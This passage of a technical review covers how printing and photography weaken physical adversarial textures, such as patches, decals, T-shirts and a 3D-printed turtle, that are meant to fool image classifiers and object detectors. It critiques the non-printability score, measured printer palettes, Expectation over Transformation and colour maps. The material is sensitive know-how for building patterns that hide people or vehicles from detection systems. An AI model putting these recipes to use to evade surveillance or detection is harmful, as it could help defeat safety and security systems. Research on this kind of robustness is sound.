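destruction rate = Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X_adv)] · C(T(X_adv)) / Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X_adv)]

The destruction rate is the fraction of attacks that worked digitally but no longer work in the photograph, counted over all the test images. If the model recognises 80 of 100 clean images, the attack fools it on 60 of those 80, and the model recognises 15 of those 60 again after printing, the destruction rate is 15/60, or 25%.

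The destruction rate can reveal changes that overall accuracy misses. With the single-step method at ε = 16, the model recognised 36.3% of the adversarial images in digital form and 36.4% in photographs of the prints, but the destruction rate was 12.5%. Some images had stopped fooling the model, and presumably a similar number had started to.

The destruction rate does not account for whether the model still recognises the clean print. If a printer smeared every image beyond recognition, the model would misclassify all the photographs and the destruction rate would be zero. Kurakin and colleagues guarded against this by reporting accuracy on the clean photographs separately. A stricter version would count only the images whose clean prints the model still recognises.

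"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" also repeats the test using only images for which the model was confidently right about the clean version and confidently wrong about the adversarial one. The destruction rate for the single-step method at ε = 16 fell from 12.5% to 5.1%, but the rate for the most subtle iterative method rose from 72.2% to 87.5%. The paper suggests that iterative methods often reach high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel values that don't survive printing and photography. A texture's confidence score on the computer may therefore be a poor guide to how well its adversarial effect will survive printing.

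### Why a faithful print can fail and a distorted one can work

For a small perturbation, the change in the model's score is roughly g · d_obs, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the image. Suppose the correct class leads the wrong one by 4 points, and the designed perturbation would shift that gap by 10 points in the attacker's favour. A print that preserves the perturbation's direction with a gain of 0.56 shifts the gap by 5.6 points, enough for the wrong class to win. If the correct class had led by 7, the same print would have failed. The same loss in printing can therefore defeat one attack but not another, depending on how far the designed shift exceeds the correct class's lead.

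The model's score is also more sensitive to some parts of the pattern than others, but gain weights all texels equally. Losing half of a perturbation's energy in printing could do little harm if the loss is in areas that barely affect the score, while losing a tenth could ruin the attack if the loss is where the model is most sensitive. An attacker with access to the model could weight each texel by its gradient, although the gradient changes as the object moves.

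A faithful print can still fail. When Wu and colleagues held their best poster upside down, its colours, detail and print quality were unchanged, but it performed poorly. They concluded that the attack relied on something specific that the detector had learned and that a merely similar pattern would not work. *AdvScene* makes the broader point that an installed patch stays fixed while its effect changes with distance, pose, apparent size and the surrounding scene.

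The physical test by Shrestha and colleagues is harder to interpret. They used only colours that their printer could reproduce, and none of the printed decals succeeded. The 95% upper limit on the success rate was 0.133, which is what zero successes in 21 independent trials would give. The simulation had predicted a rate of 0.121, so the result is compatible with the decals working as predicted. Ruling that out would have taken 24 trials without a success. The pattern as a whole may also not have survived printing, even though each colour was printable, and they did not measure the observed perturbation.

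### Separating the printer from the camera

A photograph taken at the target's working distance combines the losses from printing and imaging. To separate them, one can measure the same print twice, once in close-up with a calibrated camera and once with the target's camera at its normal distance. For stripes of a given period, the gains from printing and imaging roughly multiply, so if the close-up shows a gain of 0.6 and the distant photograph shows 0.3, the camera and the distance account for a factor of about 0.5.

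The same approach works for attack success. The experimenter renders the object with the designed texture, renders it again with the texture measured from the print, and finally photographs the real object in matching views. If the success rates were 80%, 65% and 30%, printing would have cost 15 percentage points and everything after it 35. (The split is approximate, because a perturbation that printing has already weakened has less strength to spare when the camera weakens it further.)

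A simpler method is to change one component at a time. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) photographed the same printed images from different distances and compared the destruction rates. Any increase in the rate therefore came from imaging. Changing the distance severely disrupted most of the attacks it tested.

The choice of camera can change which print looks most accurate. Biton and colleagues compared three digital patches with their printed versions. Of the three, patch 3 showed the smallest difference through a stereo camera and a dashboard camera, but the largest through an iPhone 16. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) also cites research in which differences between cameras strongly affected the stability of attacks, because each camera processes its sensor readings differently.

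Wang and colleagues expect a high-resolution printer, smooth art paper and a camera with more pixels to preserve more of a pattern. These expectations are reasonable, but measuring the size of each effect requires experiments that change the printer, the paper and the camera separately.

Attackers often don't need to separate the errors introduced by the printer, camera and lighting. *TRAP* (2026) describes printing a board of reference colours, photographing it where the attack will happen and training a small neural network to convert the digital colours into the photographed ones. This makes simulated patches look more like real ones. But because the network learns all the errors as a single conversion, it can't be used to identify which source caused a mismatch, and it may stop working if the lighting changes.

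*Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark that renders 3D face models wearing adversarial glasses, hats and masks from different angles and under different lights. The team built it because earlier studies had used different printers, volunteers and surroundings, which made their results hard to compare. The benchmark does not simulate the colour difference between a digital patch and its print, although the team considers existing corrections compatible with it. Its success rates are useful for comparing how well attacks work across poses and lighting, but they can't show which attack printing would weaken most. A subtle texture could rank higher in the benchmark than it would as a physical object.

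### Paper dolls and translucent prints

Wu and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether printing or imaging does more damage to an adversarial patch. Their printed posters worked less well than the same patches in simulation, and they considered three explanations. The camera and detector might degrade the picture through coarse pixels and compression. Pasting a patch in digitally might leave artefacts around its border that help the attack. Finally, the large printed posters might look different from the digital patches.

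Wu and colleagues printed 20 photographs from a standard dataset on paper, placed separately printed paper patches on the people in them, and photographed these "paper dolls". The patches worked only slightly better on the dolls than they had as posters. Because the attacks weakened even though the small printouts looked faithful, the researchers attributed most of the loss to the imaging process, including pixelation, compression and the camera's processing.

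The argument is plausible for paper, but it depends on accurate printouts, and Wu and colleagues don't report measuring the colour or contrast of theirs. A print can look right while losing a perturbation, as with the blurred grey texture described earlier. Their patches were fairly robust to this kind of loss, though, because they were only 250 by 150 pixels and the optimisation included a small penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

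Translucent resin weakens the argument, and how much depends on the size of the patch. If one of these patches were 40 centimetres wide, its finest stripes would have a period of about 5.3 millimetres. They would keep 94% of their contrast under the single Gaussian blur assumed earlier for resin, or 68% with the long tail. At that size, imaging could easily remain the larger problem. The resin could matter more for small objects photographed at close range, like the earlier 10-centimetre example.

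Making the paper dolls from resin instead would also give misleading results. Shrestha and colleagues could use model cars because shrinking an object and moving the camera closer by the same factor leaves the picture unchanged. But the distance that light travels inside resin does not shrink with the doll. At a tenth of the size, the stripes' period would fall from 5.3 to 0.53 millimetres, and they would keep about 0.2% of their contrast under the single Gaussian. Researchers would then attribute to the printer a loss that the full-size object would hardly suffer.

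A fairer test would compare full-size patches, one on paper and one in resin, each with a matched clean print. If all the prints were mounted in the same place and photographed by the same camera, they would share nearly all the imaging losses. Any remaining gap in attack success would come from the material and its printer. Close-up measurements of gain could then show whether colour shifts or lost detail caused that gap.

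## Restricting the texture to colours the printer can make

Attackers try to avoid losing a perturbation to clipping by building the texture from printable colours. Many add a penalty for colours the printer can't make. A stricter approach limits the optimisation to a short list of colours.

### The non-printability score

Sharif and colleagues (2016) introduced the penalty for an attack on face recognition that used eyeglass frames printed on glossy photo paper. Their non-printability score compares a pixel p̂ with every colour p on a list P of printable colours and multiplies the distances together:

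NPS(p̂) = ∏ |p̂ − p|, for all p in P

Each pixel's score is the product of its distances from the colours on the printable list, and the texture's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. If a pixel matches any colour on the list, one of those distances is zero, so the pixel's score is zero.

Suppose the list of printable colours contains black (0, 0, 0), white (1, 1, 1) and a dusty red (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), with red, green and blue values running from 0 to 1. A pixel's score is the product of its distances from these colours. A dusty red pixel is 0.82 from black, 1.03 from white and 0 from the listed dusty red, so it scores 0. A vivid red pixel (1, 0, 0) is 1 from black, 1.41 from white and 0.52 from the dusty red, so it scores 0.73. The optimisation adds these scores, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the attack's own loss. It will therefore move the vivid red towards the dusty red unless the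 vivid red lowers the attack's loss by more than it raises the penalty, so a finished texture can still contain colours that the printer can't make.

Because the distances are multiplied, adding a printable colour to the list can raise a pixel's penalty even though the printer reproduces that pixel's colour as well as before. The vivid red would score only 0.52 without white on the list, and adding white raises its penalty by 41%. Long lists exaggerate the problem. With 30 printable colours, a typical distance of 0.6 gives a product of about 0.0000002, which is almost no penalty, while a typical distance of 1.1 gives about 17.

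*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) uses only the distance to the nearest printable colour, which avoids both effects. The vivid red then scores 0.52 whether or not white is on the list. The patch designed with this version is about 40 centimetres wide and hides the person holding it from a detector.

Both versions depend on how closely the list matches the colours the printer can make. Thys and colleagues refer to the colours of "a common printer" and don't describe measuring one. Sharif and colleagues measured their printer's output by printing a palette covering a fifth of the possible colours, photographing it and reducing the more than 10,000 colours in the photograph to a list of 30. Shrestha and colleagues complain that researchers usually calculate the score from a generic colour set. They also describe Sharif and colleagues' 2016 list as a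 fixed reference palette, overlooking that it came from a printed one.

In *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) also apply the penalty for unprintable colours to full 3D textures, optimising a camouflage for a whole vehicle with added terms for smoothness and concealment. A list of printable colours made for photo paper would be a poor guide to the colours possible in resin or silicone.

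The score also measures distance in red, green and blue values, where equal steps can look very unequal. Adding 0.2 to the red value turns mid-grey pinkish, a Delta E 2000 change of about 19, but changes pure green by less than 1, which hardly anyone would notice. If the starting colour is the nearest one on the list, the score is 0.2 in both cases. This matters most when the print has to look right to people, since the target model receives red, green and blue values.

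More seriously, the score is calculated for each pixel separately. A black and white checkerboard scores zero at any size because the printer can make both colours, yet resin would blur a fine checkerboard to grey. The orange and black cheetah described earlier had the same problem. Sharif and colleagues and Thys and colleagues both add a second penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. This helps, but the penalty discourages sharp edges equally on every material, whether the material blurs the texture by a tenth of a millimetre or by two millimetres.

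### Measuring the printer before optimising

In a preprint from September 2026, Shrestha and colleagues measured the colours their printer produced, then restricted the optimisation to those colours. They used the chart of 216 colours mentioned earlier. The printed colours differed from the requested ones by a median of 14.4 Delta E 2000 units, and by more than 24.9 for one colour in twenty. They were also about 46% less vivid on average. The researchers then reduced the chart to eight colours by grouping similar ones.

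Their optimisation repeats the following cycle 3,000 times:

1. It filters out detail too fine for an aerial camera and changes each region of the decal to the nearest colour in the palette.
2. It simulates a print, with random variation in the ink, the reflectance of the base material, the gloss and the lighting.
3. It places the decal on a vehicle in a simulated aerial image and runs two models on the result. SegFormer-B0 is a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, and RetinaNet is a detector.
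4. It works out which changes to the decal would weaken both models' response to the vehicle, and applies them.

The first step makes the palette a hard limit. It also creates a difficulty, because a small change to a colour usually leaves its nearest palette colour the same, so the gradient there is zero. The software gets around this by calculating the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. It also adds a penalty that pulls colours towards the palette:

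−β log Σ exp(−ΔEₖ / β)

where ΔEₖ is the Delta E 2000 distance to the k-th palette colour and β is 0.25. A simple distance to the nearest colour would pull towards that colour only. With this formula, a colour that is 2.0 from one palette colour and 2.1 from another feels 60% of the pull from the first and 40% from the second, so it can still go either way. If the second were 5.0 away, its share would be practically zero.

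The decal also had to resemble an ordinary cargo marking, and the marking's colours were added to the palette. With all the restrictions, the optimisation controlled 1,386 values, compared with 196,608 for an unrestricted decal of the same resolution.

Shrestha and colleagues believe that nobody had previously measured a specific printer's gamut and imposed it during optimisation. Sharif and colleagues came close, but they used their list of measured colours only to calculate a penalty, so the optimisation could still produce colours the printer couldn't make.

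### Two decals that differ only in their palette

To isolate the effect of the palette, Shrestha and colleagues optimised a second decal with a common default palette, an evenly spaced cube of red, green and blue values. The two decals shared all 17 recorded settings, including size, training images and number of steps. Colours in the cube decal were a median of 8.0 Delta E 2000 units from the nearest colour the printer could make, compared with 0 for the measured-palette decal.

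They optimised each decal three times from different random seeds and tested all six results on 2,534 simulated images of three vehicles that they had kept out of the optimisation. The test covered eleven models, including CLIPSeg, an open-vocabulary model that looks for whatever a text prompt describes. They ran CLIPSeg with three prompts. With one of them, it found no vehicles even without a decal, so they could not measure the decals' effect for that prompt.

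As a control, the team also tested the original cargo marking at the same size, without any optimisation. Net success is a decal's success rate minus the control's. The table gives the average success rate over the three seeds before this subtraction. Both decals have the same control, so the change in the fifth column is also the change in net success. (It comes from unrounded values.)

| Model | Control | Colour cube | Measured palette | Change | Do the three-seed ranges overlap? |
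|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 0.173 | 0.655 | 0.775 | +0.120 | No |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.001 | 0.106 | 0.147 | +0.041 | No |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.017 | +0.005 | No |
| FCN-R50 | 0.012 | 0.187 | 0.213 | +0.025 | Yes |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.060 | +0.010 | Yes |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.003 | 0.037 | 0.035 | −0.003 | Yes |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 0.326 | 0.553 | 0.434 | −0.120 | No |
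| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 0.370 | 0.536 | 0.414 | −0.122 | No |
| YOLOv8n | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.044 | −0.018 | No |
| FCOS | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.056 | −0.010 | No |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.027 | −0.007 | Barely separate |
| RetinaNet | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.051 | −0.002 | Yes |

The first six rows are closed-set segmentation models, which choose from a fixed list of classes. The measured palette clearly did better on three of them, although after the first seed, before the repeats, it had seemed better on all six. It did worse on CLIPSeg and on two of the four detectors, YOLOv8n and FCOS.

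Three seeds per palette is a very small sample. If the palettes were equally good, the two sets of three results would separate completely by chance in one comparison out of ten, or about one of the twelve rows. Seven rows clearly separate, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole table. However, the rows aren't independent, because the same six decals produced all of them.

The +0.005 difference on SegFormer-B2 also amounts to only about 11 of roughly 2,200 images. DeepLabv3-R101 has the largest gain, but it detected the vehicle in only 27% of the images without a decal, so its rates are based on a minority of the test set.

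The choice of control affects the net figures even more. On SegFormer-B0, the measured-palette decal from the first seed had a success rate of 0.127, compared with 0.082 for a plain grey square of the same size and 0.001 for the cargo marking. The decal's net success is therefore 0.045 against the grey square and 0.126 against the cargo marking. The marking seems to be an unusually weak control because it can make a vehicle easier to recognise. On the box truck, it improved the model's outline of the vehicle in 98% of images. Using it as the control doesn't affect the comparison between the palettes, which share it, but it makes both attacks look stronger than they would against a blank sticker.

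Both decals in the comparison had a restricted palette, so their results don't show that printable colours work better than unrestricted ones. When the team let every pixel take any colour and removed the other restrictions, the success rate on SegFormer-B0 was 0.265, about twice that of the measured-palette decal. With a smaller decal, 1.2 metres wide, imposing all the restrictions cut the rate from 0.042 to 0.001. These tests changed the detail and design as well as the colours, so they don't show how much of the loss comes from the palette.

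### Chroma, number of colours and hue

The obvious explanation for the gains is that a duller palette with fewer colours stops the optimisation from relying on vivid, intricate detail that won't reach the camera. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with eleven more decals on SegFormer-B0, changing only the palette. One decal reused the measured palette as a reference.

| What changed | Palette | Success rate |
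|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference) | 8 measured colours, mean chroma 32.8 | 0.151 |
| Chroma | 8 colours, mean chroma 16.4 | 0.103 |
| | 8 colours, mean chroma 47.7 | 0.146 |
| | 8 colours, mean chroma 58.6 | 0.142 |
| Number of colours | 3 colours | 0.110 |
| | 5 colours | 0.119 |
| | 16 colours | 0.107 |
| | 32 colours | 0.126 |
| Hue | Random hues A | 0.035 |
| | Random hues B | 0.113 |
| | Random hues C | 0.136 |

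Making the eight colours more vivid did not clearly weaken the attack, which suggests that low chroma was not the advantage. Palettes with mean chroma above and below the cube's 54.6 did almost as well as the measured palette. The differences, 0.005 and 0.009, are well below the typical variation between seeds of 0.018. Making the colours much duller did reduce success.

The number of colours doesn't explain the gains either. Success neither rose nor fell steadily as the palette grew from 3 colours to 32. Three colours did about as well as the full cube, which averaged 0.106 on this model.

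For the last three palettes, the team kept the lightness and chroma of the eight measured colours and gave each one a random hue. The results ranged from 0.035 to 0.136, a wider spread than any other change produced. They concluded that the particular colours matter, and that averages such as mean chroma do not capture what the optimisation uses. They do not explain why the measured colours suited this model.

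The hue explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin, and weaker than the evidence against the simple explanations. The wide spread comes mostly from palette A. The other two random palettes scored 0.113 and 0.136, in line with the rest of the table. Each palette had only one seed, and nobody has repeated the test on a model where the measured palette did worse.

A printer's gamut contains far more than eight colours. If some printable palettes work much better than others, it would make sense for an attacker to try several and keep the best, instead of accepting whichever eight colours the grouping produces.

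### Photographs of the printed decals

Shrestha and colleagues printed the measured-palette decal and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, indoors and on a driveway in three kinds of lighting. In 21 of the pairs, the camera height, adjusted for the scale of the models, matched one covered by the simulation. RetinaNet found the vehicle in every photograph in those 21 pairs, both with and without the decal.

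The upper limit of 0.133 from this result is compatible with the simulation's prediction of 0.121 for views from nearly overhead. Even if the decals worked exactly as predicted, a set of 21 independent photographs would show no successes about 7% of the time.

However, the photographs weren't fully independent, because they came from only seven camera poses and photographs from the same pose tend to give similar results. If each pose counts as one attempt, the upper limit rises to about 0.35. The researchers estimate that a proper test would need around 100 pairs.

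Three closer pairs fell outside the simulated range, so the team excluded them from the calculation. RetinaNet detected the bare vehicle in two of them, and in one of these the decal worked, reducing the model's confidence from 0.570 to 0.356. Excluding the three pairs was reasonable because simulated attacks on SegFormer-B0 were also much more successful at close range. Including them would give one success in 23 attempts and an upper limit of about 0.19 on the success rate.

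The decal had little effect on confidence scores either. With it, RetinaNet's confidence fell by an average of 0.024 over the 21 pairs. One pose accounted for nearly all of this, with a fall of 0.150. Excluding that pose, the average fall was 0.003.

RetinaNet was also unlikely to show a clear effect in the test. Averaged over all viewing angles in the simulation, it missed 5.1% of vehicles with the measured-palette decal and 3.4% with the control. At a rate of 5.1%, 21 independent photographs would contain no misses about a third of the time. The segmentation models had responded much more strongly, but the team couldn't test one physically. SegFormer-B0 outlined the bare die-cast vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs, perhaps because die-cast vehicles look different from the rendered ones in its training images.

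The test therefore leaves open whether the decals don't work, work about as often as predicted, or work only on models that the photographs couldn't test. It also can't show whether measuring the palette helped, because the team didn't print the cube decal for comparison. The cube decal would in theory have lost more in printing, since the printer couldn't reproduce many of its colours.

All the decals were flat prints. The same procedure could work for a 3D printer if the attacker made the chart in resin, with the same thickness and core as the object. The resulting palette would differ, and it would still not account for light spreading between neighbouring colours.

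### Textures limited to a few pigments

Some attackers limit the number of colours for practical reasons, such as making camouflage from paint or plain stickers. *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) enforces this limit as a strict rule and contrasts it with the softer non-printability score.

Their software stores a list of probabilities for each pixel, one per allowed colour, and sharpens it before mixing the colours. Suppose the probabilities for three colours are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If sharpening means squaring them and rescaling the results to add up to 1, they become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A second round gives 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02, so the mixture is close to the first colour. The calculation stays smooth, so gradients can pass through it. At the end, the software gives each pixel its single most probable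 colour.

The team tried two versions of the rule. In the first, the optimisation adjusted both the colours and their positions, while in the second it could only arrange five colours taken from typical backgrounds. They tested the textures with the simple renderer used for the optimisation and with Blender, which produces more realistic images. The success rates below are averages over three detectors, after subtracting any vehicles that the texture made easier to find.

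| Restrictions on the texture | Simple renderer | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Blocks about 15 cm wide | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| No texture on windows and similar parts | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Both of these, with a few colours chosen by the optimisation | 68.4% | 42.2% |
| Both of these, with five fixed background colours | 12.7% | 44.6% |

With a fixed set of colours, replacing the chosen colours with background colours ruined the attack in the simple renderer but made no real difference in Blender. There, both limited palettes did about as well as a texture with unlimited colours and the same parts left bare. Some of the Blender result may have little to do with optimisation, because a random arrangement of the five background colours had a success rate of 20.2% there. That arrangement also covered the windows, so it isn't an exact control.

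A short list of colours may still include some that the printer can't make. When the optimisation could use any colour, it tended towards saturated ones, which are the most likely to fall outside a printer's gamut. But someone can measure and correct each colour on a short list individually. On a jetting printer, an attacker could go further and use only the pure resins. Areas of a single resin need no halftoning, so they would have no dots, but their edges would still blur. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, so they didn't test any of this on a real object.

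Clothing designers face a similar problem because camouflage fabric usually has only a few colours. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) notes that blending colours by probability can't produce discrete ones. It instead uses the Gumbel-softmax method, which adds random noise to the log probabilities before sharpening them. Each draw is then close to a single colour, and more probable colours are drawn more often. *AdvTiles* (2026) uses a variant to choose whole tiles for a garment, so that the attack depends less on the whole pattern being in view.

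*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) fixes the palette. It scatters 256 points over the pattern, gives each a colour, and colours every pixel to match its nearest point. The optimisation can move the points but not change their colours. On simulated clothing, a person detector's average precision was 0.59 to 0.70 for random patterns in the same colours and 0.26 to 0.29 for the optimised patterns, so the drop must come from the arrangement.

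But the arrangement worked only with the colours it was made for. Repainting the patterns in other palettes removed most of the effect, and changing a single colour preserved it only if the change was limited. This fits the hue results from Shrestha and colleagues. A printer that shifts every colour also changes the palette, though its errors would usually be milder than a change from desert to woodland colours, and nobody has tested how large a shift would stop these patterns working on real fabric. Still, the finding is a good reason to measure the printer's palette before optimising. An attacker who optimises the arrangement for ideal colours and then substitutes the nearest printable ones may lose the effect, even if every substitute prints perfectly.

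## Optimising the texture to survive printing errors

Even printable colours come out slightly wrong, and the errors vary. An attacker can simulate these errors during optimisation, so that the texture has to work after printing as well as before. The simulated errors can be guesses or based on real prints.

### Expectation over Transformation

Athalye and colleagues introduced Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which optimises a texture for its average effect over many random changes. It searches for the adversarial texture x' that maximises

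mean over t of [log P(y | t(x')) − λ‖LAB(t(x')) − LAB(t(x))‖]

Here x is the clean texture, y is the wrong class the attacker wants, and t is one random combination of view, lighting, camera noise and printing error. P(y | t(x')) is the probability the classifier gives y for the resulting picture. The second term is the CIELAB distance between the adversarial and clean pictures under the same t, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalises that visible difference.

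The logarithm heavily penalises occasional complete failures. Suppose texture A gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99 in three pictures and 0.01 in a fourth, while texture B gives it 0.6 in all four. A has the higher average probability, 0.75 against 0.60, but its average logarithm is lower, −1.16 against −0.51. B would therefore score better under EOT if both textures were equally visible.

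One optimisation step for a 3D object works like this:

1. The software draws 40 random combinations of rotation, distance, background and the other changes. Rendering is slow, so it can reuse up to 80% of the previous step's poses, but at least 8 must be new.
2. It renders the adversarial and clean textures under each combination.
3. It runs the classifier on each adversarial picture, takes the logarithm of the wrong class's probability and subtracts λ times the CIELAB distance.
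4. It averages the 40 results and calculates how each texel would change that average. The gradient passes back through the colour changes and the renderer.
5. It moves the texture slightly in the direction that raises the average, and clips any colour value that leaves the permitted range.

A change that helps in one picture and hurts in another mostly cancels out in step 4. After many iterations, the texture contains mainly changes that help across the whole range of conditions.

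The range of simulated errors can also be too wide. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme case of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which no texture could survive. In less extreme cases, a wider range generally requires a larger perturbation, so simulating errors that the printer never makes can make the perturbation larger than necessary.

### Random colour errors

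To simulate their 3D printer's colour errors, Athalye and colleagues multiplied each colour channel by a random number between 0.7 and 1.3, then added a random offset between −0.15 and 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. A red value of 0.5 could print as anything from 0.20 to 0.80. They separately simulated lighting changes, which could halve or double the brightness, and camera noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1.

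These ranges cover some realistic colour losses. If the sampled scale is 0.7 and the offset is 0.15 in all three channels, mid-grey stays the same and every other value moves 30% closer to it, dulling the whole texture. The decals that Shrestha and colleagues printed lost about 46% of their chroma, so the simulated printing errors alone might not have covered that printer's colour loss.

The simulated errors also weaken the perturbation only moderately. The offset shifts the clean and adversarial textures equally, so the difference between them stays the same. The scale changes a difference of 8 levels to between 5.6 and 10.4, so the pattern keeps at least 70% of its strength. Clipping at the edge of the gamut can erase a difference completely, and scattering in resin can erase fine stripes. The simulated changes include neither effect, although the renderer may blur the texture a little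 when it resizes it.

If the attacker guesses the range wrongly, the perturbation can be too weak or unnecessarily strong. Suppose a texture has to shift the classifier's scores by 4 points to change the answer. To succeed at the lowest simulated gain of 0.7, it must be designed to shift them by 5.7 points. If the real printer has a gain of 0.55, the printed texture shifts the scores by only 3.1 points and fails. If the real gain is never below 0.9, a designed shift of 4.4 points would have been enough, and the pattern is more visible than necessary. Athalye and colleagues similarly predicted that a more accurate printer, or a more detailed model of its gamut, would have let them use smaller perturbations.

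Later attacks don't always simulate the printer. *PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) names colour distortion from printing and photographing a pattern as a main challenge for camouflage that must work from many angles. But its data augmentation simulates only changes in brightness and changes in camera position, for which an image-generating model fills in the background.

### The turtle and the baseball

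Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle designed so that Inception-v3, a classifier from 2015, would label it a rifle, and a baseball designed so that it would be labelled an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down.

| Object | Chosen wrong class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

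The classifier correctly identified all the photographs of unmodified prints, so ordinary printing errors didn't cause its mistakes on the adversarial ones. When the attack missed its chosen class, the classifier often gave an answer similar to that class, such as "revolver" for the turtle or "coffee" for the baseball. Counting any wrong answer as a success would raise the attack's success rates to 98% for the turtle and 90% for the baseball.

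The researchers also tested textures in simulation, where the classifier chose the intended wrong class in 83.4% of views on average. This is close to the printed turtle's 82%, but the two figures are too different in origin to show how much printing weakened the texture. The simulated figure is an average over 200 combinations of object and wrong class (ten objects with 20 classes each), and individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points. The simulated tests also used different random changes, which included no printing errors. Clean textures were harder to recognise in simulation as well, where the classifier was right in only 68.8% of views. To measure the loss from printing, the researchers would have needed to render the same turtle and baseball in views matching their photographs.

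They also didn't test the colour-error term separately, which would have required printing a second turtle optimised for the same views and lighting but without that term. They showed a 3D print beside a laser-printed copy of its texture and the original file. The colours clearly differed, so the attack succeeded despite large colour errors. It might have succeeded without the term, because the simulated lighting already changed the colours considerably.

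The team added the term because colours varied from print to print, but reported tests of only one adversarial turtle and one adversarial baseball. Testing several prints of the same file would have shown whether the attack was robust to that variation. The team also had the unmodified prints needed to measure the observed perturbation, but used them only to check the classifier's predictions.

### Using data from real prints

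Attackers can replace some guesswork with measurements. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) fitted a formula that predicts printed colours. *Connecting the Digital and Physical World* (Jan, Messou and colleagues, 2019) trained a neural network to imitate printing and photography. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* used a more direct method, printing and photographing the image at every optimisation step.

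| Source | Data from real prints | Printed material and camera | Target models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 960 pairs of colours | T-shirt, iPhone X | YOLOv2 (2017), Faster R-CNN (2015) |
| Jan and colleagues | 200 pairs of images | Inkjet prints on paper, iPhone 6s | Inception-v3 (2015) |
| *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples* | 113 printed sheets | Laser prints on paper, iPhone 13 Pro | ResNet-50 (2015) |

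All three used fabric or paper, so their success rates don't carry over to resin or silicone.

### Fitting a colour map

Xu and colleagues printed a colour chart on a T-shirt, photographed it and matched each printed colour with its value in the file. They then fitted a quadratic formula to the pairs. For the printed red value, a full quadratic has the form

R_print = a₀ + a₁R + a₂G + a₃B + a₄R² + a₅G² + a₆B² + a₇RG + a₈RB + a₉GB

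where R, G and B are the values in the file. Green and blue have their own coefficients. With only 30 coefficients to find, 960 pairs are plenty.

The simulation includes the formula, so the optimisation works with predicted printed colours and does not have to avoid unprintable ones. Xu and colleagues preferred this to the non-printability score, which requires choosing a weight for the penalty and has abrupt changes in slope that make optimisation harder.

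A colour map can also steer the perturbation towards colours where changes survive printing. Suppose the printed red value is 0.1 + 0.9R − 0.4R². Raising R from 0.20 to 0.25 raises the printed value by about 0.036, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds only 0.008. The gradient is therefore smaller for the vivid colour, so the optimisation will tend to put its changes where they will show up in print. However, a quadratic is too smooth to reproduce a sharp gamut limit, and may predict a small difference where the printer produces none.

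A fixed map predicts one printed colour for each file colour, so it corrects the printer's average error but not the variation between prints. Athalye and colleagues preferred random colour errors for this reason. Xu and colleagues used both approaches, combining their map with random noise, blur and changes in brightness and contrast.

The finished T-shirts were meant to stop detectors from finding the person wearing them. Xu and colleagues counted a video frame as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but found another person in ordinary clothes. Against YOLOv2, the success rate was 74% in digital tests and 57% in new videos of people wearing the printed shirt. Against Faster R-CNN, it fell from 61% to 47%.

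The comparison with two other shirts doesn't show a clear benefit from the colour map. One shirt used the same method without simulated wrinkles. The other used the patch method of Thys and colleagues, which relies on a non-printability score.

| Shirt design, tested on YOLOv2 | Digital | Physical | Share of digital success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour map and wrinkles | 74% | 57% | 77% |
| Colour map, no wrinkles | 48% | 37% | 77% |
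| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 75% |

If the map greatly reduced printing losses, the first two shirts might have kept noticeably more of their digital success than the third. On YOLOv2, all three kept about the same share. On Faster R-CNN, the first two kept 77% and 76% and the third kept 64%, but the third shirt's success rates were so low (22% digital and 14% physical) that a change of a few percentage points would greatly alter its ratio. The digital and physical videos also showed different people and places, and the third design differed in more than its treatment of colour. Only a shirt made the same way but without the map could show how much the map helped, and Xu and colleagues didn't report one.

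The map treats each colour separately, so it also can't predict blur. Xu and colleagues handled blur partly by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. With a weak penalty, the pattern worked in 82% of digital frames but only 51% of physical ones. Tripling the penalty reduced digital success to 74% and raised physical success to 57%. They suggest that the camera did not capture the sharper pattern well. The test didn't separate the camera's effect from the fabric's, so the fabric may also have contributed.

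### Learning to imitate printing and photography

A neural network can in principle learn effects that a colour formula leaves out, such as blur and ink texture. Jan and colleagues printed 200 ordinary photographs, photographed the prints and trained an image-to-image network on the pairs. One part of the network turns a file into a simulated photograph of its print. A second part is trained to distinguish simulated photographs from real ones, and the first is trained to make them harder to tell apart.

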